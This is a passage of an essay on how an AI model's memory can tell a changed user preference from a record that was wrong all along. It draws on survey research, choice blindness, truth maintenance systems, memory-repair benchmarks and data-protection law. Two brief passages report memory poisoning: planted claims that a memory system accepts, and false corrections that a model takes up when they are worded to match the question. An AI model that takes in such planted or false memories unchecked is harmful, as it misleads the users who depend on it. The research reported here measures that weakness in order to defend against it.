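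Weighing questions this way seems to work better than asking by habit. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar method that satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences on one benchmark. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did worse than the new method.

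Sometimes it takes less effort to act and let the user object than to ask first. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) treats questions before an action and corrections after it as separate sources of information. Corrections work for Mara's current tastes, because she'll complain if the wrong dish arrives, but they work badly for checking the assistant's conclusions from March, which she may never see.

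An assistant can also ask too many questions. In *MemoSync* (2026), a study of developers who managed a coding agent's memory together with the agent, participants wanted fewer repeated confirmations of preferences they had already stated. One thought the agent should fix errors it found without first reporting them and waiting for approval. That is reasonable when the agent can check what is correct. Mara's assistant can't be sure what is correct without asking her, but it should reread the March conversation first.

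### What survey researchers learned from reminders

Repeating the same question every year in a panel survey produces a lot of false change. Rips, Conrad and Fricker (2003), in *Straightening the Seam Effect in Panel Surveys*, cite a comparison of a large American survey with official records. Between the last month covered by one interview and the first month covered by the next, the survey overstated the number of people joining or leaving benefit programmes by 20% to 135%, depending on the programme. Within the period covered by a single interview, it understated changes by up to 64%. Rips and colleagues ran experiments over six to eight weeks and concluded that people who can't remember will either guess or repeat an earlier answer.

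Many surveys therefore use *dependent interviewing*, in which the interviewer reminds people of their last answer. *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors* (Al Baghal, 2016) analyses a UK study in which 22.6% of answers changed between interviews when people were not reminded. When they were reminded, they initially reported a change in 11.3% of cases. However, some of them may be hiding real changes or repeating old mistakes by agreeing with the interviewer.

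Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, compared wordings of the reminder in three experiments. Two used the Innovation Panel, a test sample of the British household survey Understanding Society, with 2,577 answers in 2010 and 1,903 in 2014. The third was a German telephone survey with 15,868 answers from 1,325 people. The questions reminded people of their last answer and then asked "Is that still the case?", "Has that changed?" or another variant, though the German survey asked some people without a reminder.

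In both British experiments, "Has that changed?" produced more reports of change than "Is that still the case?". Some people who said yes to "Has that changed?" went on to give the same answer as the year before. Once Jäckle and Eckman corrected for this, the gap between the two wordings shrank in 2010 and was no longer significant in 2014. In Germany, "Has that changed?" produced fewer reports of change, and they couldn't explain the reversal.

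Al Baghal's results suggest that the presence of an interviewer matters. Face to face, 19.9% of answers to "Has that changed?" initially reported a change, against 9.1% for the "still" version. On the web the figures were 6.8% and 6.4%. A typed chat is probably closer to the web survey, while a voice assistant might get more of the reflexive yeses. (Al Baghal and Jäckle and Eckman both use the 2010 data, so their findings aren't fully independent.)

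In Germany, Jäckle and Eckman also checked answers about jobs and benefits against administrative records. The answers matched the records on whether something had changed in 85.4% of cases, and no wording, with or without a reminder, did significantly better overall. Reminders helped only when the records showed the same job type or benefit in both years. In those cases, people who got either of the two main reminders were more likely to report it correctly and less likely to report a false change than people who got none. When someone had newly started a type of job or a benefit, the most common answer under every wording was that they'd had it both years. Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is that still the case?", partly because "Has that changed?" confused people in Britain.

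### When the reminder is false

Most of the reminders in those experiments repeated what people had really said. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) uses a processing mistake in a German panel study to examine what happens when the reminder is false. Interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the last interview, although the households had said then that it had ended. Official records were available for 354 of them. The reminder was false for 280 households, and 64.3% of these did not correct it. It was true for the other 74, which had wrongly said that the benefit had ended, and 91.9% of these accepted it.

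The interviewers asked until when the payments had continued, without asking people to confirm the reminder, so anyone who disagreed had to object unprompted. Whether people accepted a false reminder depended most on how hard the facts were to remember. If the benefit had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4% accepted it, compared with 48.2% if it had ended at least 14 months before. Signs of low motivation, such as lack of interest in the interview, didn't predict who would accept it. The mistake also affected answers about the present, with 12.0% of those who accepted the false reminder misreporting whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1.0% of those who objected.

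Suppose Mara reacted like these households. If the assistant told her she was vegetarian in March and she didn't correct it, the probability that the record was wrong would fall only from 64% to 55%. Deleting the conclusions would be the better choice whether or not she objected, so the question would have no value. It would have value only if she failed to correct a false record less than about 31% of the time. She may well do better than that, since most people remember whether they ate meat more easily than when a payment stopped. But the example shows that a badly worded question can waste her time even when a reliable answer would be useful.

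Interviewers can also ask first and mention the old answer only if the new one differs. In *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing*, Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014) compared this method with giving the reminder first. They had 202 first-year students in the Netherlands report their monthly income four times at three-month intervals. Without any reminder, 25% of reports were identical to the previous one, compared with 42% when the reminder came first and 34% when it came only after a large difference. In a statistical model, the standardized estimate of how far errors carried over from one interview to the next was about 0.08 with the reminder first and 0.02 with the later check. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero in this small sample. Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders conclude that reminding people first carries some risk and checking afterwards doesn't, but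 neither method made the answers more reliable.

A much larger Dutch study is more favourable to reminders. The country's Labour Force Survey stopped using them in 2010, and in *Dependent Interviewing*, Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2021) compared the periods before and after. They linked 86,075 people's answers to an employment register and used a model that allows for errors in both sources. Reminders nearly halved the odds that someone with a temporary contract would mistakenly report a permanent one, and the study found no increase in repeated errors. However, people who wrongly reported a temporary contract repeated the error more than 99% of the time even without a reminder, so reminders could hardly have made repetition more common. Someone who misunderstands their contract probably still misunderstands it at the next interview, three months later.

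Reminders therefore reduce careless mistakes, but they can't be relied on to expose a false record. This is a bigger concern for an assistant than for a survey, because a survey repeats what the person said last time, while "Mara is vegetarian" is a conclusion the assistant drew itself. If it tells her "you said you were vegetarian", the reminder is false even if she was.

### From jobs to preferences

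Most of these experiments concern facts such as contracts and benefits, which researchers can check against official records, but there are no such records of what people prefer. Al Baghal notes that people are also more likely to form an attitude on the spot than to recall it from memory. Two of the British questions were about attitudes, one about the respondent's own health and one about wanting to move house. The results were much like those for the factual questions, except that when the interviewer offered "changed" before "the same", people reported a change in 11.8% of answers about attitudes and 7.8% of answers about facts. Two questions are too few to settle how reminders affect preferences.

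The evidence is better on how people remember their past attitudes. In 1986, the political scientist Gregory Markus published a study of Americans who had given their views on issues such as women's equality and the legalization of marijuana in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers. Many had changed their minds without realizing it, and on the specific issues, the answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973.

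In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and adjusting for how much they think they have probably changed. Most attitudes seem stable to us, so we assume we held them all along. When people expect to have changed, they overestimate the change. In an experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, students who had taken an ineffective study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

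Mara could make either mistake. If she has drifted back to eating meat without much thought, she may say that she was never really vegetarian, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that its earlier memory was a mistake. If she has just read a book about changing her diet, she may exaggerate how different she was in spring. She probably remembers what she ate better than how she felt about it. Markus's result covers nine years and Mara is looking back only six months, so it shows the direction of the risk better than its size.

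A false reminder can distort memory, and it can also lead people to justify a choice they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

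Thomas Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and colleagues applied the method to political attitudes in 2018. They secretly reversed some of the answers 140 people had given about political issues, then showed them the altered answers. Participants corrected only about half of these. When they rated the same issues again, their attitudes had moved toward the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also argued for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

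If an assistant reads a wrong record back to a user, the user may come to hold the preference it states. Suppose Mara has no firm views about meat, and her assistant says, "You're vegetarian. What made you choose that?" She may mention animals or the climate, find those reasons persuasive, and order a vegetarian meal. Her order would then seem to confirm the record, although the assistant had helped to cause it. A committed meat eater would probably correct the assistant, so the danger is greatest for weak or new preferences, which are also the ones an assistant is most likely to get wrong and to ask about.

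### Her word on September and her word on March

Even though people can be this mistaken about themselves, their statements about their own minds usually have a special standing, which philosophers call *first-person authority*. One influential explanation, in Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), is that people decide some of their attitudes instead of observing them. If a waiter asks Mara whether she wants the lamb, she makes up her mind by thinking about the lamb, not by studying her past orders. A friend might predict her order correctly, but only Mara can decide what it is.

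Moran's critics argue that this covers too little. Krista Lawlor describes a woman who wonders whether she wants another child and looks for clues in her feelings and daydreams. She is interpreting evidence about herself, and simply deciding wouldn't give her the answer. Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that people always know their own attitudes by interpretation, much as they know other people's. He cites experiments in which people confidently give false explanations of their own choices. Brie Gertler raises a different problem. Someone who thinks about a question to find out what she believes may form a new belief in the process, so her answer doesn't show what she believed before.

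These objections make little difference for tonight's dinner. If Mara forms a preference for lamb while answering the waiter, she now wants lamb, and the assistant should order it even if her entire history points to risotto. Cravings and long-term wishes are harder to settle just by deciding, and she may be wrong about whether she'll enjoy the meal, but she still gets to choose her dinner.

Her answer about March is different because she can't decide now what she preferred then. She has to remember it or work it out. She is usually the best source, since she knows who the recipes were for and whether she told a white lie about her diet, which the assistant may not know. But Markus's participants were also the best sources on their own attitudes, and many were wrong.

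The assistant should usually believe what Mara says, because it has no business cross-examining her and its own evidence is often a three-word note. If the record came from an inference and she says it was wrong, her account fits the evidence and the assistant should accept it. Believing her is not enough when she contradicts herself. Suppose she wrote in March, "I haven't eaten meat since January," and now says that she has always eaten it. She has given two accounts of the same months, the first at the time and the second from memory. The second would carry more weight if she added that she had only made the earlier statement to avoid explaining her guest's diet.

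The assistant can act on what she says she wants now without arguing with her. It can keep both statements with their dates and leave the question of March open unless something important depends on it.

### Four ways to ask Mara

An assistant that wants to know about March can't simply borrow the best survey question. A survey that asks "Is that still the case?" mainly needs to know the current situation. For Mara, the answer "no" would be true both if she had changed and if she had never been vegetarian. Here are four possible wordings:

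| The assistant's question | Mara's answer | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| "My notes say you're vegetarian. Is that still the case?" | "No" | She changed, or the record was wrong |
| | "Yes" | The lamb is an exception, or she is going along with a false record |
| "My notes say you're vegetarian. Has that changed?" | "Yes" | She changed, or she means only that the note no longer fits |
| | "No" | She is still vegetarian, or she never was |
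| "My notes say you were vegetarian in March. Have you changed, or was that wrong?" | "I've changed" | She has new information or new tastes |
| | "It was wrong" | The assistant misread her, she misspoke, the scope was too wide, or she had no settled preference |
| "Do you eat meat these days? Did you in March, when you asked me for recipes for a dinner?" | "Yes, but I didn't then" | She changed |
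| | "Yes, and I did then too" | The record was wrong, or true only in some situations |
| | "No" | The lamb is an exception, or it is for someone else |

The third wording is the shortest that separates change from error, but it gives Mara only two choices. Neither fits if she is a vegetarian who eats lamb once a year, so the assistant should add "or is this a one-off?" The third wording also begins by reading out the record, which carries the risks that Eggs and Jäckle found.

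The fourth seems the best choice when the answer matters. It doesn't tell her what the assistant believes about her. It mentions the dinner, which should help her remember March without suggesting an answer. It asks what she ate, which she is likely to remember better than how she felt about it. If her answer contradicts the record, the assistant can still show her the record afterwards, as in the Dutch income experiment, and she can compare it with her own account.

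It has weaknesses too. It consists of two questions, so if the answer will affect only future meals, the assistant should ask just the first. And what she ate isn't always what she preferred. If she spent the winter eating her sister's vegetarian cooking but wanting steak, she would truthfully say that she ate no meat in March. The assistant would then record a change of preference, even though a record that she preferred vegetarian food would have been false from the start.

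None of the four shows why she changed, and the assistant may need the reason to judge how widely the change applies. An open question such as "What changed?" is safe enough once she has said in her own words that something did. The assistant shouldn't ask her to explain a preference that it has only read out to her, because giving reasons made the shift larger in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments.

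The best question also depends on what the assistant doesn't know. *Vision* (2026) discusses a home assistant that controls the blinds. If it knows nothing about a user's habits, it might ask what they usually prefer. If it knows the preference but not the situation, it should ask about the situation, such as whether the user is working at a screen. For Mara, "Is the lamb for you?" would be a sensible first question if she often orders for guests. *Vision* also suggests letting users set a budget for how often the assistant may ask.

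### Whether assistants ask

Current assistants don't ask such questions very well. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 541 requests along with conflicting memories. The memories conflicted because the user preferred different things in different situations, because the user kept adopting and dropping a habit, or because the sources disagreed. Each request left out the information needed to choose between the memories. Two other models scored every reply from 0 to 4 on five skills, including noticing the conflict, showing suitable uncertainty, and asking for the missing information. All five models scored lowest on asking. For habits that users kept adopting and dropping, the average score for asking was below 0.7, although the models described the users' histories accurately.

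Always asking wasn't a good policy either, because it delayed help without necessarily addressing the conflict. Yang and colleagues had more success when the model first chose whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait, or suggest something easy to reverse, and then wrote its reply. The two-step method helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

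An assistant also can't ask about a conflict that its memory has lost. When memory systems had to extract the information from conversations themselves, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-MEM in 47.0%. The benchmark doesn't cover Mara's problem directly. Its conflicts can arise even when every record is true, so a model could do well on it without ever asking whether an old record had been true.

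Models that can use tools may ask even less. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models 21 tasks, with five attempts at each, and stored memories about impatient users. The models could reply in conversation, but they rarely asked for clarification and mostly went straight to using the tool.

Hossain and colleagues built a memory system that can ask the user about a contradiction. When a new statement conflicts with a stored preference, the system estimates the probabilities of six responses: keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one's scope, revise it, quarantine the claim until more evidence arrives, or ask. It asks if the probabilities are too evenly spread, at most about once in twelve interactions. In tests with simulated users, it accepted 83.5% of genuine changes and 11.5% of planted claims, or 24.7% of planted claims when the attacker knew how the system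 worked. It was designed to tell real changes from attacks and, like HabitusMem and TOKI, has no separate response for a record that was never true.

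## Writing the answer back and repairing what was built on the old record

Once Mara has answered, or the assistant has decided not to ask, the assistant has to update its memory. Changing the record is quick, but finding what else it has affected takes longer, because since March the assistant has also made *derived memories*, which are summaries, profile lines and plans built from earlier records. One is the meatless June party menu. Another is the profile line "likes vegetable cookery", which the assistant added in April because it had recorded her as a vegetarian.

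### What to do after each verdict

If Mara's preference changed on 1 August, the assistant ends the old preference on that date and starts the new one (rows B and C). It then reviews only the plans that reach past 1 August. The June menu can stay, but a standing grocery order needs to be updated. It is less clear what to do with the profile line. People who go back to eating meat may still like cooking vegetables, but the assistant's only reason for the line no longer holds. It should keep the line for the spring and treat it as unconfirmed for today.

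If the record was wrong, the assistant replaces it for the whole period it covered and re-examines every memory derived from it, whatever its date. The assistant can't change the June menu, which the guests have already eaten, but it can stop treating that menu as evidence of Mara's tastes and stop offering it as a model for her next party. It must also delete "Likes vegetable cookery" unless something else supports it. If Mara asked in May for ways to cook aubergines for herself, the assistant can keep that memory and record the request as its new source.

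If she says "stop using what you know about my diet", the assistant stops using the record and anything else that would reintroduce the same information. That includes the profile line, even if the aubergine request also supports that line. The menu needs no correction, since she hasn't said it was wrong. She can still open the menu in the old conversation, but the assistant shouldn't plan from it.

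If the question stays open, the assistant should keep both explanations with the evidence for each, and act in the way that does least harm under either. The earlier estimate of what a question is worth compared deleting the conclusions with keeping them. A third option is to set them aside, which means leaving them in storage but not planning from them. Suppose this costs Mara a minute of extra explaining in either case:

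| Action | Minutes lost if the record was wrong | Minutes lost if it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the conclusions | 0 | 6 |
| Keep using them | 10 | 0 |
| Set them aside | 1 | 1 |

Setting them aside is the best choice whenever the probability of an error is between 10% and 83%. At 64%, the probability for Mara's inferred record, setting them aside loses one minute, compared with 2.2 minutes for deleting them and 6.4 for keeping them. The assistant would then ask before reusing the June menu, and wouldn't choose recipes based on the profile line alone.

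### Links from conclusions to their reasons

These procedures require the assistant to find everything it built on "Mara is vegetarian". A search for similar text will miss some of it, since a list of restaurants may not mention her diet. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their memory system as a descendant of it.

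In Doyle's system, every statement has one or more justifications. A justification lists other statements that the program must believe and, if needed, some that it must not believe. A statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. Mara's case might look like this:

| Statement | Justification |
|---|---|
| Mara is vegetarian | She asked for vegetarian recipes, and nothing shows that they were for someone else |
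| A menu without meat suits her party | She is vegetarian |
| She likes vegetable cookery | She is vegetarian; or, separately, she asked for aubergine recipes for herself |

When Mara explains that the recipes were for a guest, the statement "Mara is vegetarian" loses its justification, and the program marks it out. The program then follows the links to the menu and marks that out too, because it has no other justification. The line about vegetable cookery stays in because the aubergines still justify it. The program keeps the statements it has marked out, along with their justifications, so it can bring them back in if her explanation turns out to be mistaken.

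The labels "in" and "out" don't include dates, so the statements themselves must. If a user stops being vegetarian in August, "vegetarian in June" should stay labeled "in", along with the June menu based on it, while "vegetarian in September" becomes "out".

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version suits cases where the assistant doesn't yet know whether the preference changed or the record was wrong. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so a program can work with incompatible explanations at once. "The June menu suited Mara" holds if she changed in August but not if the record was wrong. "Likes vegetable cookery" is supported by the aubergine request and holds under both explanations, so the assistant can keep using it without settling what she ate in March.

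PACMI adds degrees between in and out, so a memory can be active, in need of verification, useful only as history, or superseded. The memory "Likes vegetable cookery" would need verification after a change. In a test of 300 questions, removing the step that follows the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test didn't cover the hardest part, which is finding them.

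The best time to record a link is when the assistant draws the conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested this with an assistant that publishes software and remembers which items passed a security check. An item may depend on a signing key that someone revokes weeks later, and the warning mentions only the key. Their system, Tether, stores the exact versions each result relied on. If one of those fails, the assistant treats the old result as unsettled. In simulated histories, an assistant with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe through something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than an assistant that checked everything. The share of unsafe items published with Tether rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when users mentioned the dependencies in a different session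 from the check. Mara's assistant should likewise link the menu to her diet record while planning the menu, when it still has the record in view.

A repair can't reach a conclusion if nobody noted that it was based on the old record. *MemTX* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method. The system revokes beliefs, withholds summaries and profiles until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources, and reverses actions where possible. It logs the actions it can't reverse, which would include a menu for a party that has already happened.

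Current memory systems do little of this. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or invalidated source records in six systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. The systems could still use between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items. The researchers' method withdraws everything derived from a record before repairing any of it, so nothing outdated stays in use if the set of links is complete. After corrections, however, it restored only 45.1% of the items it might have rebuilt on one benchmark and 33.1% on another.

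Throwing out all the old conclusions wastes good work, though it is simpler. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with linked projects, in which an audit receipt becomes invalid while finished software remains usable. On the paper's scale, leaving the plan alone produces an average loss of 1/4, resetting both projects produces a loss of 1/8, and correcting only the receipt produces no loss.

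The assistant also has to follow the links, and language models often don't. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes with links to their sources and let them check two of the sources before making a business decision. One note stated a restriction that a newer record had lifted. The models checked that note's source about one time in five, and about three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated restriction. When the experimenter assigned one of the two checks to that source, decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. "Mara is vegetarian" is the same kind of note, because it sounds settled and rules things out. Software should therefore follow the links automatically after a correction, not leave the choice to a model.

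### Deciding what is broken and rebuilding it

Where links are missing, a model can look for conclusions that a new fact may have undermined. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. It first scans broadly for pairs of an old statement and a later event that might affect it. It then rereads the original observations in order and decides whether the event rules out relying on the statement now. For example, a new destination invalidates the train recommended for the old one, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary.

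On a benchmark where events undermine old information without contradicting it, TRACE scored 52.3%, 88.8% and 54.4% with three models, 18.5 to 27.5 points above the best of the five methods in the main comparison. Removing its search for undermined statements lowered the 52.3% score by 25.8 points. TRACE had no consistent advantage on another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old. A system that reconciles its memory at every write scored 80.6% on part of the first benchmark, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens.

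TRACE could find a restaurant list that depended on Mara's diet even though nobody had linked the two. But it checks only whether a statement still applies, so the assistant would also need the verdict about March to know whether to revisit June.

A memory system can detect that a stored conclusion is out of date and still replace it with a wrong one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and correction separately, using a year of invented email, calendar entries and other records for each simulated person. Some memories depended on the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts" for people they had met a certain number of times recently. After the person changed a definition, a system that never detected the change had the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. A system that detected nearly every change and used a small language model to recompute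 the values was right for 6.7%.

Xu and colleagues express the share of correct values after a change as

(1 − m) × r + m × a

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of re-derived values that are right, and a is the share that are right among the items it missed. Their four open-weight models got at most 25% of the changed definition-based values right, while ordinary software that applied the definition exactly got at least 91%. Suppose a memory misses 10% of changes and a is 7%. With r at 25%, it ends up with 23% correct, and catching every change would raise that only to 25%. With r at 91%, it reaches 83%. A derived memory that is really a calculation, such as how often Mara buys meat, should therefore come from a program. No formula produces "likes vegetable cookery", so rebuilding it takes a capable model that can see all the evidence.

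Models also tend to discard too much after a retraction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to select the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when this should have changed the answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. Writing out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Similarly, a model told that Mara was never vegetarian may delete "likes vegetable cookery" even though the aubergines still support it. Listing the remaining justifications beside each conclusion should help, though the experiment didn't test that.

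### When the old record still has influence

Marking a record as invalid doesn't always stop an assistant from acting on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, langmem and cognee with a revoked company policy and its replacement. An agent queried the memory with an ordinary question, then chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the revoked policy allowed. The test used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

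Graphiti and Mem0 both returned a record they had marked as revoked together with its replacement. Graphiti did this by default, and Mem0 did it only after the researchers changed a setting that normally hides expired records. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. The agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was superseded. A filter that removed revoked records before they reached the model lowered it to zero.

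Of the other systems, Langmem and cognee kept no revoked record to return when the researchers entered the policies directly. Zep returned revoked records without their status, so an application couldn't filter them out. When the researchers described the policy change in plain text, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, while the other three systems never did. For Mara, the filter should hide "vegetarian" from ordinary planning but make it available when she asks about the past or the assistant is repairing its conclusions.

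A model can also answer from an old text even when a correction accompanies it. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied memories that save a model's processed reading of a text so that it needn't read the text again. The experiments on corrections used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and texts of 6,000 tokens with one outdated fact. They included only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the old one. When a single correction accompanied the old text, the model used it on about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. Whether the June menu suited Mara is such a question, since it depends on what was on the menu and what she ate. With 512 updates, only one of them relevant, the figure fell to 9%.

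Wording mattered more than the method of delivery. The model used the new fact on 44% of questions when the fact was stated alone, but on 93% when the correction repeated the question it answered. It also accepted 88% of false corrections in a similar format, so an attacker could use the same wording. Rebuilding the memory is safer but takes more computation. For a compressed kind of saved memory, the least demanding rebuild that preserved quality took about half the computation of starting again. After 13 updates with a method that took one-fifteenth of the computation, the memory was no measurably better than one never updated. Stronger models may handle corrections better, but an assistant that keeps a written profile of Mara would do well to rewrite it instead of adding "Mara eats meat" at the bottom.

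### How law and accounting treat the difference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes errors from changes. Article 5(1)(d), as quoted in the University of Glasgow's *Inaccurate Personal Data*, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", so the duty to update depends on what the data are for. The rest of the provision, quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *Data Accuracy Principle* (2022), requires organisations to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate for their purpose. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data rectified and incomplete data completed, if necessary with a supplementary statement. Mara could use such a statement to add "for a guest" to the March record.

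The ICO, which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, says data are inaccurate if they are incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. Its code for journalists, *Use accurate personal information*, adds that information doesn't become inaccurate because of facts that didn't exist at the time. A news archive stays accurate as long as readers can tell that it is an archive. By the same reasoning, if Mara stops being vegetarian in August, "Mara was vegetarian in March" remains accurate, but an undated "Mara is vegetarian" doesn't.

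An organisation may also keep a record of its own mistake. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* says the organisation should then record the mistake alongside the correct data, such as when a doctor's diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The ICO also advises organisations to label the mistake clearly, record where data came from and note any challenges to their accuracy. A bitemporal memory with provenance and a "never true" status can do all of this.

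The EU's Court of Justice judges the accuracy of personal data by the purpose for which it was collected. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017 under the law that preceded the GDPR, a trainee accountant asked to see his exam script. The Court held that a candidate's answers are personal data, but that the right to rectification doesn't allow the candidate to correct wrong answers afterwards. The script is meant to show what he knew on the day, and his mistakes help to show that. The script would be inaccurate if, say, the examiners had mixed it up with someone else's.

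*Deldits* (C-247/23) concerned a record that may have been wrong from the start. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) recounts that Hungary granted a refugee asylum in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. The medical certificates gave their gender identity as male, but the authorities registered them as female. The Court said that if the entry was meant to identify the person, it would appear to refer to their lived gender identity, and left the Hungarian court to check this. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that a record is inaccurate but may never require proof of surgery.

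In Mara's case, the purpose test can give different answers for the same words. If she eats meat, "vegetarian" is inaccurate in a profile the assistant uses to choose her food, but accurate in a log of what the assistant had recorded on 20 June. The March conversation, like the exam script, should stay as it was written, even if Mara now regrets her wording.

Accountants make a similar distinction under the international standard IAS 8. If a company discovers a material error in earlier accounts, it restates the past figures. If it only changes an estimate, such as how long a machine will last, it applies the new estimate from then on. When it can't work out an error's effect on every earlier period, it corrects the figures from the earliest date it can. An assistant could do the same when it knows a record was wrong but can no longer trace all the early conclusions drawn from it.

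Under IAS 8, a company that can't easily tell a change of accounting policy from a change of estimate treats it as a change of estimate and leaves past figures alone. This rule doesn't cover doubt about whether something was an error. An error means that the company overlooked or misused reliable information that it had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. Mara's inferred record would count as an error, because her message said "for a dinner". If she had falsely told the assistant that she was vegetarian, an accountant might well treat her later explanation as new information and leave the past alone. An assistant shouldn't do the same. The IAS 8 test is whether the company prepared its accounts properly, but the assistant needs to know which of its conclusions are false, whoever was at fault.

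### When the user wants the history erased

Repair depends on the old record, its source and its links, and a user may ask the assistant to delete all three. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The right has exceptions, such as for legal claims, but none for keeping a complete history for future repairs.

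*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that invalidating a record can preserve the evidence for it, while deletion has to cover the source, derived memories and cached copies that fall within the request. Deletion also leaves less to rebuild from. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the method restored 45.1% of items after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion on one benchmark, and 33.1% and 5.1% on the other.

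The assistant should first stop using the record and everything linked to it, which it can do immediately. Next it should rebuild any linked items that also have support outside the scope of the request, and delete the other linked items. It should delete the record, its earlier versions and the links only after that, because otherwise "likes vegetable cookery" could survive with nothing to show where it came from. It also has to delete the March conversation, or a background process may read it again and infer once more that Mara is vegetarian. The assistant can keep a note that it deleted something on 15 September, as long as the note doesn't reveal what. Before Mara confirms the deletion, the assistant should tell her that it won't be able to explain afterwards why the June menu had no meat.

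A user's wording may not show what she wants. "Forget that I'm vegetarian" could mean that she has stopped being vegetarian, that she never was, that the assistant should stop using the record, or that it should erase the record. The assistant can stop using the record at once, since that is right in all four cases. It can then ask whether she also wants the history deleted, since deletion is the only step it can't undo.

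## What respect for the user's autonomy requires

An assistant that misjudges Mara's March record may throw away good menus or keep using bad ones. It also misunderstands her, which she may mind even if it always orders the dinner she wants. Even when it correctly concludes that her preferences have changed, philosophers disagree about whether the old ones should still count.

### Getting a person's past wrong

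Suppose Mara gave up vegetarianism in August and the assistant marks its March record that she was vegetarian "never true". Its memory now implies that she ate meat all along, and it has lost both the conviction she held in spring and her decision to give it up. Other users would have more reason to be hurt. If someone stopped drinking two years ago and the assistant marks its old notes about wine as mistakes, it will still order the right drinks, but its memory will no longer show that the person quit, which may be the hardest thing they ever did.

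The opposite mistake, recording an error as a change, gives Mara a past she never had. If she wanted the recipes for a guest and the assistant records that she used to be vegetarian, it may keep suggesting ways to return to that diet. That is a nuisance for her, but it's worse for someone who asked about gambling addiction for an article and now gets advice for former gamblers. In the *Deldits* case, recording a change would have implied that Hungary's original entry for the refugee's gender had once been correct.

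How much this matters depends on the kind of preference. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished what people do for enjoyment from their *critical interests*, which make their lives go better or worse. In *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Bae quotes Dworkin's remark that people who don't share his tastes "are not making a mistake". If Mara has come to like olives and the assistant thinks she always did, it has hardly wronged her. For tastes, then, we can judge which mistake is worse by the practical consequences.

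Values are different because people usually change them for reasons. If Mara decided in August that eating animals isn't wrong, that judgement is part of how she understands herself, and an assistant that treats the change as a correction of an earlier error loses it from its memory. For values, mistaking a real change for an error is usually worse than the reverse. But someone whose assistant wrongly remembers them as a former supporter of an extremist party would surely rather it had forgotten a real change of opinion.

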